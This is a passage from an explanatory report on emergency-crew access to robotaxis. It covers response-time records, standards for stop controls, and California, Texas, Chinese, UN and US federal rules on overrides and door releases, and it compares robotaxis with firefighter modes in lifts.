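The most useful record is a set of times, because each one points to a different remedy.

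| Time to record | What a long time suggests |
|---|---|
| From arrival to an open door and chocked wheels | The crew doesn't know the procedure |
| From the first call to a person answering | The crew has the wrong number, or the company has too few staff |
| From the answer to manual mode | The identity check is slow, or the car has a fault |
| From manual mode to a clear road | The controls are unfamiliar |
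| From giving up on the phone to a clear road | The crew lacks a winch or practice with it |

By this measure, the Dallas times in the second and third rows are long. The record should also include mistakes that happened to do no harm, such as shutting the door again or standing in front of the car before it was secure, and any step where the crew had to check the guide. After changing the procedure, the department should test it with a different crew, because the first one now knows what to expect.

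A city can test the phone line more often and without a car. If dispatchers place 36 calls at random times over three months and staff answer every one within 30 seconds, the city can be 95% confident that fewer than about 8% of calls take longer than that in ordinary conditions. The company shouldn't know in advance when the calls will come. These results don't show how quickly staff would answer during a power cut.

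### Passengers get no rehearsal

A robotaxi company can't order its passengers to attend a drill the way a fire department can order its crews. If a passenger takes 100 rides a year and needs the emergency stop once in a million rides, they would need it on average once in 10,000 years, so it is reasonable for them to skip a two-minute drill. If a million such passengers did the drill twice a year, they would spend about 67,000 hours a year preparing for 100 emergencies, and many would have forgotten it by the time they needed it.

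Airlines describe the exits before every flight, but passengers don't practise opening them, and trained cabin crew are there to give orders. A robotaxi passenger has only a screen or a voice for instructions. A short spoken message at the start of a first ride is worthwhile because it at least tells the passenger that a stop control exists. Having passengers practise pressing it would be harder to justify in traffic, but they could do so while the car is still parked.

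Passengers who leave a Cybercab by pulling the lever lightly learn where it is without meaning to, whereas ordinary rides don't teach them where to find a cable under a mat. They don't practise pulling the lever all the way, because doing so can damage the car. If passengers could pull a release fully without damaging the car, they could rehearse the whole emergency movement each time they got out.

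## What standards and laws require

Few rules for driverless machines describe the controls in detail, so a carmaker can mostly decide for itself whether passengers can safely practise with a door release. Standards for factory robots do specify how an emergency stop must work, but robotaxi laws deal more with how quickly the company answers the phone and clears its cars from an area.

A standard has legal force only when a law refers to it, a customer writes it into a contract, or a court uses it to judge whether a manufacturer took reasonable care. In the European Union, machinery law requires an emergency stop on most machines, and regulators presume that a manufacturer who follows a listed standard has met the matching legal requirement. ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, covers machinery, and American law doesn't apply it to cars, so Tesla can label a button STOP even though it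 only requests that the car pull over.

### Standards for robots

| Standard | Who follows it | What it requires for stopping | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 | Makers of machinery in general | An emergency stop with priority over other functions and a deliberate reset | Current edition from 2015 |
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Makers and installers of industrial robots | Emergency stops for the robot and the cell around it | Revised in 2025 |
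| ISO 3691-4 | Makers of driverless industrial trucks, including warehouse carriers | An emergency stop, and detection of people in the truck's path | Current edition from 2023 |
| ISO 13482 | Makers of personal care robots | Stop functions, including an emergency stop | First published in 2014 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Makers of industrial robots that balance actively | Not yet settled | Committee draft in June 2026 |

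None of the product standards in this table fully covers a two-legged robot in a warehouse. According to BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the proposal for the new standard, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that travels, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings.

ISO intends 25785-1 to fill that gap. The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, so its committee has to decide what an emergency stop should do on them. National standards bodies still have to vote on a later draft, and the requirements may change. Buyers therefore have reason to be wary of any maker that already claims to comply.

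ISO limits the unfinished standard to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover a humanoid that dances in a restaurant. ISO refers makers of other mobile robots to standards such as ISO 13482. The new standard could cover a humanoid on a shop's loading dock but not the same robot among the customers, where people know least about robots. Until a standard covers that case, a maker can assess the risks under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, and explain in writing why its robot crouches, freezes or drops when somebody presses stop.

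### Rules for driverless vehicles

| Place and subject | Requirement | Who is bound | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: responders' calls | Staff answer within 30 seconds, by phone and through the vehicle's voice link | Makers of deployed Level 4 and 5 vehicles under 10,001 lb | 1 July 2026 |
| California: clearing an area | The maker tells its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of an official's message | The same makers | 1 July 2026 |
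| California: override | Remote staff can immobilise the vehicle, move it or let a crew move it; an on-board override is optional | The same makers | 1 July 2026 |
| California: passengers | A voice link to staff | Makers of driverless passenger vehicles | Current rules adopted 28 April 2026 |
| Texas: responder access | The company files an interaction plan with the state | Companies that run driverless vehicles commercially | Enforceable since 28 May 2026 |
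| Texas: stopping | The vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails | The same companies | Enforceable since 28 May 2026 |
| China: exit | Side doors have mechanical releases inside and outside | Makers of cars sold in China | 1 January 2027 for new models, 2029 for models already approved |
| China: remote staff | At least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis | Robotaxi operators | Trial guide from 2023 |
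| United Nations: automated driving | The maker proves its system's safety and monitors it in use | Makers, once a country applies the rules | Adopted 24 June 2026 |
| US federal: exit | Work on a rule for door releases has begun | Nobody yet | None |
| US federal: responder access | A letter urges companies to stop obstructing crews | Nobody formally | Sent 8 July 2026 |
| US federal: manual controls | Proposed exceptions for vehicles without them | Nobody yet | Proposed March to June 2026 |

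None of the American rules in the table requires a robotaxi to have a stop control that works independently of the driving system. In California, the passenger in the flooded street would have a right to talk to somebody, but not to have a button wired to the brakes.

### California's time limits

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) became law after robotaxis caused problems for emergency crews in San Francisco. A statement from the California State Assembly (2024) presented Assemblymember Phil Ting's bill as a way to standardise how crews communicate with robotaxi companies. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then set out the detailed duties in its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The duties have applied since 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. They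 don't apply to heavy driverless lorries, which the DMV allowed on California's roads in the same set of rules.

The manufacturer must staff a dedicated line whenever its vehicles are on public roads. The staff must be able to see the vehicle's situation and answer calls within 30 seconds, and the rule has no exception for busy periods. During the San Francisco power cut, one city caller spent 53 minutes on hold, which would now clearly breach the rule.

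But California's limit covers only the wait for an answer. In Dallas, Deputy Constable Banda reportedly waited over a minute for an answer and about twice as long for control of the car. California's rule would have shortened the first wait by at least 30 seconds and left the second unchanged. A limit on the time between a crew's call and someone being able to move the car would be more useful, though it would have to allow time for an identity check.

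The two-minute limit for clearing an area covers only the time between the official's message and the manufacturer's instruction to its cars. It doesn't include the time the cars take to leave. A car 600 m inside the boundary that drives at 5 m/s needs another two minutes to get out, and in a traffic jam it may not get out at all. The official decides how long the area stays closed to the cars and can extend that time.

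An official also has to arrange the service beforehand. After an official gives notice, the maker has 30 business days to supply what the official needs to start sending messages. A city that first gave notice on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August, too late for the fireworks on 4 July. Cities should therefore sign up early with every company that runs cars on their streets.

The rules on override are the weakest part of California's autonomous vehicle regulations. Remote staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an emergency crew move it, or move it as the crew directs, all of which depend on a network connection. An on-board override system is optional. If a vehicle has one, police and firefighters must be able to use it to immobilise or move the vehicle, and the manufacturer must train them. A manufacturer that doesn't fit one has neither duty. The California DMV's *New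 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists "access to manual vehicle override systems" among the requirements but doesn't mention that the systems are optional.

A California bill that reached the Assembly in 2026 would go further. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) describes new duties on manual override, emergency procedures and "local incident technicians", and records that the Senate passed the bill 27 to 9. Another California State Assembly analysis, apparently of the same bill, adds that these technicians could move a stalled vehicle and that companies would have to tell dispatchers immediately about a fleetwide failure. Vehicles would need an override system, or the maker would have to meet an alternative condition. The technicians would take over some of the work that police and firefighters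 did in San Francisco.

California's DMV can suspend a company's permit or impose a lesser penalty by reducing its fleet size, operating hours or operating area. Manufacturers must also send the DMV quarterly reports of vehicle immobilisations. If the DMV publishes them, the public will get regular counts of stalled cars, which companies have been reluctant to provide.

### Texas and its filed plans

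Texas leaves far more to the companies. Senate Bill 2807 requires anyone who runs driverless vehicles commercially to hold a state authorisation. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the state could enforce this from 28 May 2026, the day of the Dallas explosion. The company must acknowledge that its vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition after a failure and certify that the public safety department has its interaction plan. The state's list of conditions does not include a time limit for answering a crew or a duty to fit an override.

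This puts little burden on companies and lets each write a plan that suits its vehicle, but it also explains why crews faced 18 different plans. Privately owned driverless cars don't need an authorisation, although they would present firefighters with the same difficulties.

The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) tells police that it can act against a company only if its vehicle operates in a way that could cause serious bodily injury, such as lasting disfigurement. A car that delays a fire engine for three minutes might meet that test if people are trapped in the fire, but probably not if the call is a false alarm. Police can still enforce traffic law on the spot. The state gives the company time to correct a problem before restricting or revoking its authorisation, and the company can then ask for a review and a hearing.

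### China and the United Nations

China has the clearest rule on getting out of a car. In February 2026, the government published a mandatory national standard that requires car doors to have mechanical releases both inside and outside. The outside release would let a rescuer, or a parent locked out while a child is in the back, open the door when the car has no power. The warning labels in China's record recall are a stopgap for cars already on the road.

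China's transport ministry issued a trial guide in 2023 that lets fully driverless taxis run without a safety operator aboard if the city agrees and the company has at least one remote safety operator for every three cars. A fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 remote operators on duty, compared with the 70 people Waymo had on duty for a fleet of that size, although their jobs differ. A staffing ratio doesn't guarantee a prompt answer, and some passengers in Wuhan waited half an hour to reach customer service.

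China reportedly stopped issuing new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan stoppage, while the United States still had no federal law on autonomous vehicle safety in May 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). A government that controls permits can act within weeks, but a halt gives manufacturers no guidance on how to improve stop controls.

The United Nations rules could eventually bring national requirements closer together. They consist of a regulation and a matching global technical regulation, which the United States, China, Japan and European countries supported in the June vote. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) outlines the draft global technical regulation. The draft covers the driving task, interaction between the system and its user, the manufacturer's safety management, testing, a safety case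 and monitoring after launch. A country that votes for a global technical regulation must consider adopting it into its own law but doesn't have to adopt it.

Rules of this type require a company to show that its whole system is safe. They are better at exposing overlooked hazards than at standardizing controls, because one manufacturer can present a good safety case for a ceiling button and another can present an equally good one for a door lever.

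### The federal argument over a steering wheel

In the United States, the federal government sets standards for vehicles, and states regulate their use on the road. Federal law generally bars states from setting their own standards for anything a federal standard already covers. For example, a state that required a steering wheel might face a legal challenge once federal rules allowed cars without one. California can still decide how quickly an autonomous vehicle company must answer the phone.

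NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers on 8 July about cars that had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. It rejected the idea that these are rare "edge cases" and called the failure a "functional insufficiency". The agency promised meetings by the end of the month and threatened to use its enforcement powers, but the letter created no new requirement. The letter also covered only what the car detects and does, so a company could fix everything in it and still give firefighters a touchscreen that doesn't work after a crash.

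NHTSA has been removing requirements that assume a human driver. Between March and June 2026 it proposed to exempt cars without manual controls from the standards for windscreen wipers and defrosters and from the requirement to display the selected gear. It also proposed to let makers put the tyre label on the left when there is no driver's side, and to rewrite the brake standard, which requires a foot control, so that it also fits cars without pedals. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* also lists planned changes to the rules on mirrors, lighting, stability control and sun visors.

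NHTSA's reasons are sensible but limited. Many of the standards are decades old, and a display that helps a driver choose a gear is useless in a car without a driver. The agency says its proposals would keep the level of safety the current standards require, and that removing needless obstacles will let American companies develop new designs.

But firefighters sometimes have to drive a car of this type to move it. Wipers matter to someone steering a Cybercab with the on-screen joystick in a rainstorm, even at walking pace. It is unclear whether the proposed exceptions would cover that car, because federal rules define manual driving controls broadly enough that an on-screen joystick might count. NHTSA should settle this in the final rules.

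Wilkins (2026), in *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab*, reports that McElearney of the Austin fire department wants federal regulators to require a steering wheel and says the government should be "pro-doing it the right way". Besides his worries about gloves and lost power, he objects that the touchscreen limits the car's speed and takes some finesse, so an unpractised user might turn the car the wrong way.

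A wheel is easier to use without training, as he says. But Banda couldn't use the wheel in Waymo's Dallas car until the company's staff released the car, so a rule requiring only a wheel would not have shortened his wait. A wheel within a passenger's reach also has to be locked during the ride, and an electronic wheel needs power, just as a screen does.

A better federal rule would specify what an emergency crew must be able to do. For example, one person in firefighting gloves, with no phone signal, should be able to immobilise the car within 30 seconds and then move it 20 m. If the car has no power, the crew should at least be able to steer it while pushing. Makers could meet this rule with a wheel, a plug-in controller or a device not yet invented.

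Federal standards must be objective, so that a maker can test a car and know whether it passes. A test with people doesn't easily meet that condition, because one group of firefighters may be quicker than another. Even 59 successes out of 59 would only show that at least 95% of crews can complete the task. A rule that every car must have a steering wheel is much easier to check, which is an argument for McElearney's version. NHTSA could avoid relying on a test with people by specifying features an instrument can measure, such as the size of the control, the force it takes and whether it responds to a gloved mechanical finger with the network disconnected.

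A maker whose vehicle doesn't meet existing standards needs an exemption from NHTSA, which may grant it on whatever terms it considers appropriate and can now adjust those terms as the vehicle develops. According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, Zoox received the first exemption for a passenger vehicle without manual driving controls on 30 July 2026, on condition that it keeps reporting data.

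NHTSA expects that makers may no longer need individual exemptions once it has changed the standards. It could then no longer require a control that responders can use as a condition of an exemption. The performance requirements for automated driving that the agency began work on in March 2026 could include such a requirement, but they will probably take longer than simple deletions such as removing a rule about wipers. It would be safer to finish the responder requirements first, or to include a temporary one in the rules that remove the manual controls.

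### One procedure for every make

Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, told the Los Angeles Times that companies should agree on one way to immobilise a car, open its doors and contact company staff. His crews have about four minutes to get to an emergency, and he said they won't spend that time researching which company's platform they will be dealing with.

A common procedure would also reduce training time. Suppose a city has 1,200 firefighters and six robotaxi designs, and each design takes half an hour to learn. Training everyone on all six would take 3,600 hours, compared with 600 if one procedure worked for every design.

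ISO 17840 gives carmakers a common layout and set of symbols for rescue sheets, the short guides that show emergency crews where a car's batteries and cables are. It doesn't require the cut loop, the wire crews cut to disable the high-voltage system, to be in the same place on every car. Firefighters can therefore read any carmaker's sheet, but they must first find the one for the car in front of them.

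The case against standardising now is that nobody knows which design works best. A rule written around Waymo's cars might have required disengage buttons on the steering wheel, which a vehicle without a steering wheel couldn't have. A rule that a 12-volt pack must open the bonnet of a dead car would have seemed safe until Tesla built the Cybercab with a 48-volt supply. Once crews and factories have adapted to a poor standard, replacing it is expensive, and vehicles built to the old and new standards would share the road for years.

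Regulators can avoid most of this by standardising the control's location, symbol and effect, and letting manufacturers choose the mechanism. For example, every robotaxi could have a marked control at the base of the same door pillar. Firefighters could use it without knowing whether it pulls a cable or opens a relay.

Misuse is harder to prevent by design, because vandals can find any control that firefighters can find. Suppose a marked outside control leads to one malicious ten-minute stop a year for each of 4,000 taxis, which strands taxis for 40,000 minutes in total. If the same control saves one minute in each of 500 emergencies, it is worth having only if a minute of a crew's time matters more than 80 minutes of a taxi's. It clearly does for a crew on its way to a burning flat, but it may not for one clearing up after a minor collision.

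### The firefighter's key in a lift

Lifts already have a standard override for emergency crews. The North American lift code, ASME A17.1, sets out a two-stage firefighters' mode that works the same way in every manufacturer's lifts. In the first stage, a key switch in the lobby or a smoke detector sends the lifts to a set floor, where they stay with their doors open. In the second, a firefighter takes control of a lift by turning a key inside it. The doors open only while the firefighter holds the button, and they close again if the firefighter lets go before they are fully open, so the firefighter can retreat from a burning floor.

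Both stages have a counterpart in a robotaxi fleet. California's message to clear an area resembles the recall to the lobby, because one command moves every machine out of the way. Manual mode resembles the key inside the lift. The lift code's common symbol and sequence have lasted through decades of new motors and electronics because the code specifies what the firefighter does, not how the lift carries out the command.

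The firefighters' mode for lifts entered the code in the 1970s, but a standard key for new lifts came only with the 2007 edition. Before that, a crew might need a different key for each building. Robotaxi companies have the advantage of starting with a few thousand cars, most of which they own and can modify in their own depots.

The key is the feature of lift overrides that transfers least well to cars. Copies of lift keys are sold online, but they do limited harm because a lift can only go up and down its shaft. A copied car key would be far more dangerous, so a short-lived code from the dispatcher suits manual mode better. A key adds little for immobilising a car, because opening a door is enough and a firefighter who had left the key in the fire engine would lose time fetching it.

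Because a lift has a known address, the building can keep the lift's key in a locked box by the entrance. A robotaxi may stop anywhere, and the emergency crew that responds may be from another county, so everything the crew needs has to be on the car or already with them.

Robotaxi regulators could also easily adopt the lift code's requirement that somebody test the firefighters' mode every month and record the result. If a depot worker spent five minutes a month testing each car's door releases, stop control and manual mode, a fleet of 4,000 would need about 333 hours of work a month, or roughly two full-time employees.
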